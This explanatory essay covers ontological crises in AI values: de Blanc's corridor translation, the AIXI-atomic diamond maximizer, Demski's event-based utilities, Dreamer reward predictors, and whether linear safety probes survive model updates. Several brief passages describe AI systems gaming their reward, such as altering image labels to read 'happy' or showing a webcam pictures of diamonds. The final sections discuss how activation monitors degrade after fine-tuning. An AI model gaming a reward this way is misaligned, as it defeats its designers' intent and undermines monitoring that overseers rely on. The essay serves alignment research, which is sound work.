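# Ontological crises in learned values: what happens to a trained AI's values when its model of the world changes

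## What an ontological crisis is, and where values sit in a trained network

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goals refer to one model of the world and the agent then starts using a different one. Researchers study the problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, but people also face mild versions of it.

A person wants to keep a room warm. She believes, as many physicists did around 1800, that heat is a fluid called caloric, which flows from hot objects into cold ones, and she pictures her stove filling the room with it. Then she learns that caloric does not exist and that heat is the disordered motion of molecules, which move faster in a warm room. She still wants the room warm and lights the stove as before, and she would see no reason to ask whether the discovery had changed what she wants.

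The reason this goes so smoothly is not obvious. *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses heat to argue for the general rule that when one thing turns out to consist of another, people should by default feel about the second as they felt about the first. The article presents this as advice about what to value, and concedes that someone who concluded "there is no real warmth" and stopped caring would be just as consistent. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, suspects that people never translate their values into physics, but keep their everyday model of objects and persons, go on caring about the things in it, and use a physics formula only where it improves a prediction. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reach a similar view from the theory of agents that are part of their own environment. In their view, everything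 people value exists in high-level models, the ones that contain tables and chairs, so even a radical change in the low-level physics does not affect it. The warm room is an easy case because only the low-level physics changed. In a footnote, Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens to values when the high level itself changes radically.

### Terms

An agent's ontology is the kinds of things and states it uses to model the world. Its world model is the part of the agent that represents its situation and predicts what will happen next. Two weather programs can both model the weather as pressures and temperatures but make different forecasts, in which case they share an ontology but have different world models.

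A utility function assigns each possible state of the world a number, higher for better states, and an agent that has one picks the action with the highest expected utility. The agent's utility function U is defined on O₀, the set of states in its old ontology. The states of a new ontology O₁ are not in O₀, so U is undefined for them until someone supplies a translation.

An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goals are defined over an ontology it no longer uses. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) applied the term to artificial agents. Rebinding means attaching an existing goal to the corresponding things in the new ontology. If Dai is right about people, the owner of the stove had no crisis by these definitions, because she never stopped using the ontology that contains warm rooms.

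### How a neural network learns

Early writing on the problem mostly assumed that a programmer would write the utility function, but developers do not build today's leading AI systems that way.

A neural network is a long calculation that takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or codes for pieces of text. It multiplies and adds these with a much longer list of numbers, the weights, passes the results through simple non-linear functions, and repeats this over many layers. A large language model has billions of weights or more, which start out random and are set by training rather than by hand. The training program runs the network on an example and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the target. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers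 it. The update replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size. Training repeats this step, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times.

Each layer between input and output produces a list of numbers, an internal representation of the input. Training shapes these numbers to carry whatever information lowers the loss. No one specifies in advance what they should represent, so researchers have to find out afterwards by experiment.

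A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It is hard to predict text well without representing what the text is about, so the language model gets most of its world model from this stage. Developers then fine-tune it by adjusting the same weights towards a different target. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. A standard formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Developers then train the language model with reinforcement learning, using gradient descent to make high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks, an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, replaces the reward model.

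Fine-tuning adjusts weights that pretraining has already shaped rather than storing values in a separate file, and it changes representations as well as behaviour.

### What "values" can mean in a network

The reward model's score is the most obvious candidate for where a trained system's values sit, because it is explicit and anyone can read it for any answer. But the reward model is usually a separate network that isn't used when the finished system answers users. Its scores therefore show what the training was meant to produce, and may describe the trained system poorly.

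A second candidate is the value read-out, the part of the network that turns its internal representation of a situation into a valuation or a choice. Some systems that learn to play games have an obvious read-out, a final layer that estimates future reward from the layers below it. In a language model, the read-out is whatever steers the choice of words, and it may be spread over many layers.

One can also identify a model's values from its behavior alone. If a model declines a certain kind of request under every phrasing that testers try, that stable pattern of choices can, for many purposes, be called a value.

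Researchers disagree about whether present models have goals in a stronger sense, meaning that the system represents an outcome, plans towards it, and pursues it by new means when the usual ones fail. AI agents that persist at long tasks certainly behave as if they had such goals. Sceptics reply that a large stock of habits, each tied to its context, could produce the same behaviour. Shard theory takes a position between these views, treating learned values as influences that are active in some contexts and inactive in others. The problem of ontological change arises whichever view is right, because even a habit depends on how the network represents the situation that triggers it.

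### Lost references and shifting representations

Dai's example of a crisis is a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects as basic items, and its utility function takes those objects, with their shapes and colours, as input. A prankster replaces the world model with one based on particle physics. The utility function refers to fixed symbols that the new model doesn't contain, so it throws an error and the robot crashes.

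*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) partly addresses the learned case. Its utility function refers to a model of the environment that the agent has yet to learn, so the designers must write the function without knowing the model. They therefore write specifications meant to match the right objects once the learned model contains them. Such a specification is less likely than a symbol to end up referring to nothing when the model changes, though it could presumably match the wrong object.

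A learned value has no explicit symbol that could lose its referent when the network's model of the world changes. Suppose a network represents each room by two numbers, the first tracking temperature and the second brightness. Its read-out multiplies them by the weights (1, 0) and adds the results, so a room's score is its temperature. Further training on another task then swaps the two numbers. The layers that make predictions adapt, and the predictions are as good as before. If the read-out has not been updated, however, it now scores rooms by brightness and gives a freezing but brightly lit room a high score. No error appears, because the read-out still receives two numbers to multiply by its two weights.

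In practice, gradient descent would normally update the read-out, provided that the training still included rewards for warm rooms. This is an advantage over the hand-written function, which stays as the programmer left it. However, training corrects the read-out only for situations the training data covers. In other situations the read-out still returns a number, and nothing distinguishes that number from the ones it returns for situations covered in training.

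### Four kinds of change in a world model

The first kind adds finer detail. The old things remain, and the agent learns what they consist of. Philosophers of science call the relation between the old theory and the new one reduction. In Ernest Nagel's classic account, "bridge laws" connect the terms of the two theories so that the old laws follow from the new (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intertheory Relations in Physics*). In episode *18* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), Stuart Armstrong describes a test for whether a change is purely of this kind, using one model of a gas based on pressure, volume and temperature and another based on moving atoms. The test is to translate the probabilities of one model into the terms of the other and check whether they agree. If they agree exactly, the agent has only refined its understanding. Usually they differ a little, for example because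 there are several types of atom and the ideal gas law was never quite right, so the agent has also found an error.

Sometimes a world model has to include new kinds of object. Suppose the owner of the stove buys an infrared panel, which warms her skin and the furniture while the air stays cold. She has never had to decide whether a room like that counts as warm. A more detailed model can raise the same sort of question without any new object. *Ontology identification*, an article on the online forum LessWrong, shows this with chimpanzees. Once we think of a person as a set of mental capacities, we have to decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of them. The article concludes that rebinding a goal decides a question of value, which seems right, because knowing more about chimpanzees' brains would not settle how much to care about them.

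Replacing a theory is more drastic, because some of the things it described turn out not to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of caloric and phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. In the case of the warm room, the new theory eliminated caloric but kept heat, the thing that melts ice and raises thermometers, and described it in finer detail. If the woman had wanted a certain quantity of caloric in the room for its own sake, the change would have been much harder for her. Refinement and replacement also differ by degree. Galileo's law gives falling bodies near the ground a constant acceleration, but in Newton's theory the acceleration varies with distance from the Earth's centre. The two are therefore strictly inconsistent, and Newton's theory implies only an approximation to Galileo's law.

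Lastly, a model can change its encoding and keep its content. Physicists would call the two versions equivalent theories, and the change is trivial for a human reader, but it may not be for a machine. If a thermostat set to 21 degrees Celsius gets a new sensor that reports in Fahrenheit, it will receive the number 70 when the room is at 21 degrees Celsius, and it will keep the heating off until the room cools to about minus 6 degrees Celsius. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates the difficulty of not knowing what a valued thing ultimately consists of from that of not knowing how to find it inside the agent's model. The second is likely to come up sooner. According to LessWrong's article on ontology identification, an AI will probably find a more efficient way of representing a thing long before it discovers new physics. During training, every step of gradient descent slightly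 alters a neural network's encoding.

Armstrong places all such changes on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a change of ontology. The four kinds are regions of this continuum, and a real case can fall in more than one.

### Three outcomes

A value carries over if, after its model changes, the agent still favours what it was meant to favour. In Arbital's example, someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter still does after learning what heat is.

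It breaks visibly when the agent stops, throws an error or behaves so oddly that people notice, as with the coin-collecting robot. This is inconvenient, but the owner learns that something needs repair.

A learned value is silently mis-extended when an AI confidently applies it to a kind of case absent from training and reaches an unintended verdict. Armstrong described a toy example on the AXRP podcast. An AI gets its reward from images of people, in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". Because face and word always agree, nothing in the data distinguishes a reward for smiles from a reward for the word. The AI then gains the ability to alter the text and produces images of unsmiling people labelled "happy", which score well by its own measure. LessWrong's wiki entry *ontological crisis* warns that changes of ontology could go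 undetected until they cause harm.

Armstrong proposes that the system detect when features that used to occur together no longer do, and then generate several candidate interpretations of its reward. This would expose an ambiguity that could otherwise cause an unnoticed failure. But nobody can list the candidates beforehand. His example is a classifier trained to distinguish images of a zero above a zero from images of a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the images contain hundreds, because each curve of each digit is enough to tell the classes apart. Only later data can show which of these features stop occurring together.

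This assumes that there is an intended verdict, and sometimes there may not be one. Armstrong observes that the old idea of temperature has two direct descendants, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. Dai goes further and allows that some human values may have no principled translation. A workable standard is whether the people who set the goal would accept the verdict once they knew the new facts, but it gives no answer where they would disagree with each other or have never had to choose. For example, the woman with the infrared panel is comfortable in cold air, and her old wish didn't determine whether she wanted the air to be warm or to feel warm herself.

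## A utility function written as code: the corridor and the diamond maximizer

A programmer who writes a utility function by hand knows exactly which states it covers, so translating it into a new ontology is a definite mathematical problem. De Blanc worked through one version of this problem for agents whose world models have a small number of states.

De Blanc first considers avoiding the problem by giving the agent a goal that concerns only its own inputs, such as a high number on a reward channel. The possible inputs stay the same however the agent's picture of the world changes, so such a goal never needs translation. He rejects this option because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

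### The corridor

In a finite-state model, the world is always in one of n hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. Each action x has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ, in which column j lists the probabilities of ending up in each state if the agent takes action x in state j. A single output matrix A has one column per state, listing the probabilities of the possible sensor readings there. De Blanc assumes that the sets of possible actions and sensor readings never change, so two models can differ only in their hidden states and in their transition and sensor probabilities.

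De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function U is 1 for square 4 and 0 for the others. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The three inner squares all look alike to its sensors. De Blanc thinks the agent should most plausibly still stand at the right end, though he allows that, at a stretch, it might stand one square short of it because the corridor is longer than expected.

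To get this answer from a general procedure, he looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The direction may seem backwards, but U accepts only old states, so a new state has to become an old one before U can score it. The composed function U∘φ does both steps. The map is stochastic, which means that it can spread a new state over several old ones, and the new state then receives the average of their utilities:

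(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ U(i) φᵢⱼ

Here φᵢⱼ is the probability with which the map assigns new state j to old state i.

De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' labels. If the models are identical apart from labels, φ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, the match should be close to exact. A new model that only listed the same squares in a different order would therefore leave the goal intact.

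He makes "nearly identical" precise by using a companion map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. The main idea comes from computer science, where two systems are bisimilar if each can simulate the other. If we translate a new state into old states, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back, we should get something close to what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

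De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the distributions p and q agree, and it grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p. He adds up the divergences of all the columns and looks for the pair of maps that minimizes the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula in his paper has an extra map in each of the two terms containing A, which makes the matrix dimensions incompatible. The terms as written above match his description of them in the text.

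De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

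A goal of standing on one particular old square translates into that square's row. The bottom row gives the new right end a utility of 1 and every other square 0, so the original goal carries over exactly.

### A different goal in the same corridor

De Blanc tries only that goal, and a variation not in his paper works less well. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the second row would give the five new squares utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0.

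In the old corridor, the second square was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, square 2 is one step from the left end, but the square two steps from the right end is square 3. The programmer's utility function favours neither description. The map nevertheless gives square 2 full value and square 3 about half, so the agent would value being on square 3 exactly as much as a 50.3% chance of being on square 2. No one chose this weighting, which is a by-product of a criterion that measures only how well each model predicts the other. If the programmer cared about the distance from the right end, the agent will go to square 2 when it should go to square 3.

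The half values arise because square 3 has no counterpart in the old corridor. Each inner square there was next to an end, and new square 3 is next to neither. If the agent steps left from square 3, it always arrives at square 2. Translating the same step through the old model with de Blanc's two maps gives a 51% chance of arriving at the left end, 35% of arriving at square 2 and 13% of staying on square 3. Translating square 3 itself into the old model and back recovers it with a probability of 0.276 by de Blanc's figures, and it is more likely to come back as square 2 or as square 4. His observation that a state translated and then translated back is nearly recovered is therefore too generous for square 3.

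Some other goals carry over well. An agent that wanted to be anywhere between the ends would give the three inner squares utilities of 1, 0.999 and 1, because its goal depended only on what it can see, and the criterion requires the two models to match on that. An agent that wanted to be as far right as possible, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, would end up with 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. It still prefers squares further to the right, but the step from square 2 to square 3 is worth only half as much as the step from square 1 to square 2, which could matter if it had to take risks or give up utility for each step.

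Relying on structure alone can also change what the agent values. Suppose the old model records whether a painting in the corridor is genuine or a perfect forgery, and no action or sensor reading depends on which it is. A map that swaps genuine and forged then scores exactly as well as the correct map, so an agent that valued genuine paintings could value forgeries after the translation.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it covers only a certain class of ontologies and would take too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, or if a model is continuous. He also questions his starting assumption that the agent is unsure which model is correct and separately unsure which state the world is in. An alternative would be a single large model in which the programmer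 assigns utilities to some states and the agent generalizes to the rest.

### Pointing an agent at diamonds

The programmer of the corridor agent knows what every state in both models means. The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment about an agent whose hypotheses are much harder to interpret. The task is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a convenient goal because the amount of it seems to have an exact definition: the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

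An obvious starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could predict its sensor readings and rewards from its actions, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its designers know what the output of each program means, since it is a prediction of, for example, the bits that will arrive from a webcam. They do not know what the inner workings of the program represent. A successful program might well contain a detailed simulation of the world, down to the atoms, but no general rule leads from an arbitrary program to the number of diamonds in the world it simulates. Rewarding the agent for images of diamonds would not help, because it could then put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam. (An agent trained to seek diamonds might at least have a learned concept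 of diamond to start from.)

The designers could instead restrict the hypotheses to ones they can read. Suppose they work around 1900 and know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a variant, AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms. In every simulation the number 6 stands for carbon, and each atom comes with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A fixed rule connects each simulated universe to what the webcam would show. The designers can now easily write a utility function that counts the type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms.

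Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and a cloud of electrons, and would still want diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't draw this conclusion, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. Its simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximize the amount of diamond in the imagined universe that contains the computer. We can't easily predict what it would do, and we have no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

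One could equally describe AIXI-atomic as an agent that believes in quarks but does not care about them. An agent compares actions by their expected utility, Σ P(h)U(h, a), where h ranges over hypotheses and a is the action. A hypothesis with zero probability adds nothing to this sum. A high-probability hypothesis whose utility is the same for every action adds the same amount to each sum, so it cannot affect the choice either. An agent that assigns quarks zero probability therefore behaves the same way as one that believes in them but is indifferent to them.

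Strictly speaking, AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis. An agent whose probabilities and utilities both refer to one fixed ontology cannot abandon it. If its hypotheses are too limited, its predictions get worse and worse. If they are rich enough, it reconstructs the new evidence in the old terms, as AIXI-atomic does with its giant computer. In both cases the utility function applies as before. De Blanc's agent is different because it explicitly switches from one ontology to another. This reply to the classic argument is correct, but AIXI-atomic still doesn't make the diamonds its designers wanted.

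For practical use, de Blanc imagines a programmer who writes the utility function for one comprehensible ontology and, before turning the agent on, has the function translated automatically into every other ontology the agent might adopt. An agent built this way could adopt nuclear physics and still have a complete utility function. But someone would need to supply the rule that maps objects of type 6 to nuclei with six protons, and finding such rules in general is the rebinding problem.

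One approach is to make the agent form its hypotheses in a language of causes and categories, so that designers can search them for diamond. They might look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for small things that each bond to four others of the same kind, and repeat the search whenever the model changes. The search may return several candidates, and the agent could then ask its programmers which one they meant. But "programmer" is also a term in the agent's ontology. If the agent's instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, a change of model that stops it from identifying diamonds may also stop it from identifying programmers.

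Even a successful search leaves some questions open, such as whether a crystal of carbon-14 is diamond. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds, but it weighs more and decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years. The old utility function counted carbon atoms and did not represent neutrons, so it doesn't settle the question. Defining carbon as any nucleus with six protons would include the crystal, while also requiring six neutrons would exclude it. Both definitions fit every case the designers had in mind. This is the same kind of choice as the one between squares 2 and 3, and it resembles what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that suits a purpose.

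### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's rule is that the parts of a valued thing should by default inherit its value. This gives the answer nearly everyone would want for ordinary diamond and for heat, an example Arbital says it chose partly because people can easily picture how moving particles could melt ice or warm a neighbouring object. The rule needs testing on harder examples than these. A blog post, *Ontological Crises* (2018), complains that writers on the subject typically pick cases where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

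Arbital supplies one itself. Suppose people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single thing, warmth, and then learned that the two are physically quite different. By default both would keep their value, but the discovery might lead people to feel differently about one of them. By the same rule, the carbon-14 crystal counts as diamond unless someone finds a good reason to exclude it. That is a sensible starting point, though it leaves open what a good reason would be. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that researchers have treated several different problems as one. It separates simple reductions from multiple realizability, where one high-level thing can consist of different low-level things, and from incommensurability, where the two descriptions have no common measure. Ordinary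 diamond is a simple reduction and the chili pepper example looks like multiple realizability, so the same rule could well work better for diamond than for warmth.

Arbital also suggests asking what people would have come to value if they had always known the facts and no one had told them to be upset about them. This works well for heat but doesn't help with the second square from the left. An agent that had always known about the fifth square would have wanted to be either next to the left end or two steps from the right end, and we still wouldn't know which.

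The caloric example shows that the rule also needs a limit. If people had believed that caloric fluid was what made warmth good, they could try to rescue that belief by valuing whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. Arbital instead recommends going back to the feeling of warmth that came before the theory and attaching it to molecular motion. It recommends the same approach for someone who thought goodness was whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. LessWrong's wiki entry gives loss of faith as its main example of a human ontological crisis.

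Going back also has risks, as Arbital acknowledges. Some of the moral principles people now value most may have arisen through factual mistakes. The belief that God created souls equal, for example, seems to have helped bring about opposition to slavery. Someone who discarded every principle with a mistake in its history might lose the principle that all people have rights. Arbital leaves open whether to keep explicit moral theories wherever possible, distrust those that rest on fragile reasoning, or start again from feelings alone.

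The biggest difficulty for an artificial agent is that the rule relies on unresolved feelings, which AIXI-atomic lacks. Arbital addresses its argument to people who have confused feelings about warmth and want to sort them out. An agent that had already decided to keep or drop the value would not be persuaded by an argument for doing the opposite. AIXI-atomic is settled from the beginning, because it has a rule for counting objects of type 6 and no earlier feeling about diamonds to go back to. The intention behind the counting rule is in its designers' heads, so the advice could guide them when they write the translation, but it would not persuade the finished agent to adopt one.

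### Utility without a lowest level

AIXI-atomic goes wrong because its designers defined its goal in terms of what they took to be the lowest level of physics. Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that a rational agent does not need a utility function defined this way. He rejects a view he calls reductive utility, in which each possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, the agent's preferences assign a number to each world, and a computer program could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. On this view, if the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function must include a procedure for detecting them in an arrangement of quarks. Demski says he had not seen anyone defend the whole view in writing, but he thinks many people assume much of it.

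He objects to the computability requirement with the example of a button. Pushing it on any day is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that searches a world's complete history for a push will find one if it exists, but will search forever if no one ever pushes the button. So no program can calculate this utility function for every world, although the preference seems easy to understand. An agent deciding today only needs a probability that it will ever push the button, which it can lower with each day that passes without a push.

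Demski's alternative starts from the work of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. In their framework, the agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "this ring contains a diamond", and there need not be any complete worlds underneath. High-level things like tables have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from its experience. The utilities must fit together in the following way, for any two events A and B that cannot both occur:

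U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Such an agent could learn nuclear physics by adding new events to the ones it already has, without changing the utility of "this ring contains a diamond". This matches Demski and Garrabrant's view that people's values belong to their high-level models. The agent would avoid the failure of AIXI-atomic, which stops caring about our universe once it has evidence of nuclei.

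In a review beneath the essay, a reader agrees that the ontology problem is real but thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's framework gives only a hint of a solution. In the reviewer's view, a full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and explain how the agent revises the utilities of those events as evidence comes in. The reviewer also doubts the framework is necessary, and points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents that keeps the utility function and which the reviewer thinks solves the ontology problem, with some caveats.

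The formula also doesn't determine how much the agent should value carbon-14 diamonds. Suppose the agent gives a diamond a utility of 10, then learns about isotopes and estimates that 1% of the diamonds it might make would consist of carbon-14 and the rest of carbon-12. It could value both kinds at 10, or it could value carbon-12 diamonds at 10.1 and carbon-14 diamonds at 0.1, since 0.99 × 10.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 is also 10. Both assignments satisfy the formula and agree with the agent's values from before it knew about neutrons.

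## A reward predictor trained on top of a changing world model

De Blanc's agent needed a separate translation step whenever it adopted a new model. An agent that learns its values and its world model together has to do the equivalent during training. The Dreamer agents, which learn to play games and control robots, are a useful example because the networks that estimate value are separate from the ones that model the world. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. *Nature* published the paper in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

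### What Dreamer trains on what

An encoder turns each image from the game into a compact code z. A sequence model keeps a memory h of what has happened so far and updates it at each step from the previous memory, code and action. Together, h and z make up the latent state, the agent's internal description of its situation. Separate small networks use this state to reconstruct the image, predict the current reward, and predict whether the episode will continue. Another network predicts the next code from the memory alone, which lets the agent simulate a course of action without carrying it out.

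Training adjusts all these networks together. The main part of their loss is

L = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z)

where x is the image, r the reward and c whether the episode continued. Each term is small if the network gave a high probability to what actually happened. (Two further terms keep the codes predictable.) The reward term depends on h and z, so its gradient passes back through the reward predictor into the encoder and the sequence model. Reward therefore has some influence on how the agent represents the world.

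The reward predictor estimates only the current step's reward. Another network, the critic, takes the same latent state as input and estimates total future reward, with each step counting 0.3% less than the one before. The critic learns mostly from short imagined sequences, which the world model generates and the reward predictor scores. The actor, which chooses the actions, learns to favour actions that turn out better than the critic predicted.

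In Minecraft, the rewards come from a rule that the researchers wrote. The agent gets one point the first time in each episode that it obtains each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond, with small adjustments for losing or regaining health. The rule depends only on events in the game, not on the latent state, so the same events earn the same rewards however the representation changes.

To find out how much reward shapes the representation, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the gradients from reward and value or the gradients from image reconstruction on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports a similar result for a reproduction of the next version, Dreamer 4, after training its world model for 30,000 more steps, once with reward gradients and once without. Averaged over 200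 tasks, the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they predicted, but two models can predict equally well with different encodings.

The encoding changes throughout training, and DreamerV3 handles this by continually retraining the networks that take it as input. It stores up to five million steps of experience with their rewards and replays them through the current networks. It also stores latent states, which it overwrites with fresh ones after each replay, presumably because the old ones go out of date.

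*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent called Dreamer 4. The researchers first train a world model on video, then add networks that predict rewards and actions while continuing to train on video prediction. In the last phase, the agent practises in scenarios generated by the world model, and the researchers freeze that model so that only the actor and critic change. According to a footnote, training the whole model in this phase works slightly better but requires keeping the losses for dynamics, reward and the original policy "to preserve their functions". So the designers either freeze the representation or keep training the networks that use it.

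### Rotating the representation

The earlier two-number room example shows what would happen if they did neither. The representation is φ = (temperature, brightness), with both measured relative to an ordinary room, and the read-out is V = w·φ with w = (1, 0). A warm room of ordinary brightness is (1, 0) and scores 1. A bright room of ordinary temperature is (0, 1) and scores 0, so the agent is neutral about it.

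This time, further training on prediction rotates the whole representation by 60 degrees instead of swapping the two numbers. The warm room becomes (0.5, 0.87) and the bright room (−0.87, 0.5). The rotation loses no information, since reversing it recovers the temperature and brightness exactly. But a frozen read-out still takes the first number, so it gives the warm room 0.5 and the bright room −0.87. A dark room of ordinary temperature, originally (0, −1), used to score 0 and now scores 0.87, so the agent would choose it over the warm room.

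Now suppose that training still includes the warm room with a target of 1 and the bright room with a target of 0. The new weights have to satisfy

0.5w₁ + 0.87w₂ = 1
−0.87w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0

The solution is (0.5, 0.87), the old w rotated by 60 degrees. Rotating two vectors together does not change their dot product, so the refitted read-out gives every room its old score, including the dark room, which was not in the data.

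This works because the two labelled rooms differ in both temperature and brightness. If the data contained only the warm room, gradient descent starting from (1, 0) would stop at about (1.25, 0.43). The warm room would score 1 again, but the bright room would stay at −0.87. A new encoding of the same content can therefore reverse the agent's preferences if the read-out is frozen, but it is harmless if value data keep arriving and cover the ways situations differ.

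A change of encoding can stretch and shift representations as well as rotate them. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under certain standard assumptions, the internal representations of two language models that behave identically differ only by an invertible affine map, φ′ = Aφ + b. Refitting can undo this change too, because the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw, with a constant subtracted to cancel the shift, give every old case its old score.

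The example exaggerates the danger in one respect. With only two dimensions, temperature has to rotate into brightness's old place. A large network has thousands of dimensions, so the temperature direction might instead rotate towards an unused one. The warm room would then become (0.5, 0, 0.87), while the bright room stayed at (0, 1, 0). The frozen read-out would score them 0.5 and 0, which is the right order, though the difference is smaller than before.

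### Old probes on updated language models

Researchers have used linear probes to test frozen read-outs on real language models. They record a layer's activations for many inputs and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from those activations. The probe computes w·x + b from the activations x, so it has the same form as the read-out in the example, but the model does not use its output.

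In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The 450 training prompts use the same alarming words in both classes, as in questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1. He also fitted a new probe to each successor. The table gives the results for the distilled models as AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one (0.5 is chance). The angle is how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated.

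| Base model | Probe on base model | Same probe on distilled model | Refitted probe on distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The frozen probes lost almost nothing, and refitting gained between 0.006 and 0.033. The chat models gave similar results, with rotations of 17 to 34 degrees. If rotation were the only cause of loss and the two classes were equal round clouds of points, a frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the available separation between them, where θ is the angle of rotation. That would be 82% to 86% for the distilled models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probe does not use, as in the three-dimensional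 version of the warm room.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, though, and an agent's behaviour may also depend on their size. Tsatsos also tried the probes on toxic prompts from another source, alongside benign prompts that sounded harmful. The probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Yet the AUC for separating the two sets of prompts changed by at most 0.042, so the scores seem to have shifted upwards without changing order much. An agent that acted whenever its read-out passed a fixed threshold would have behaved differently after the update.

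*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found larger losses. Frozen probes deteriorated after fine-tuning, but probes retrained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance. The updated models still encoded the distinctions the probes were trained to detect, but along different directions. The damage also depended on the kind of fine-tuning. Privacy fine-tuning did the most harm to probes for private information, while safety fine-tuning left a probe for refusals comparatively stable.

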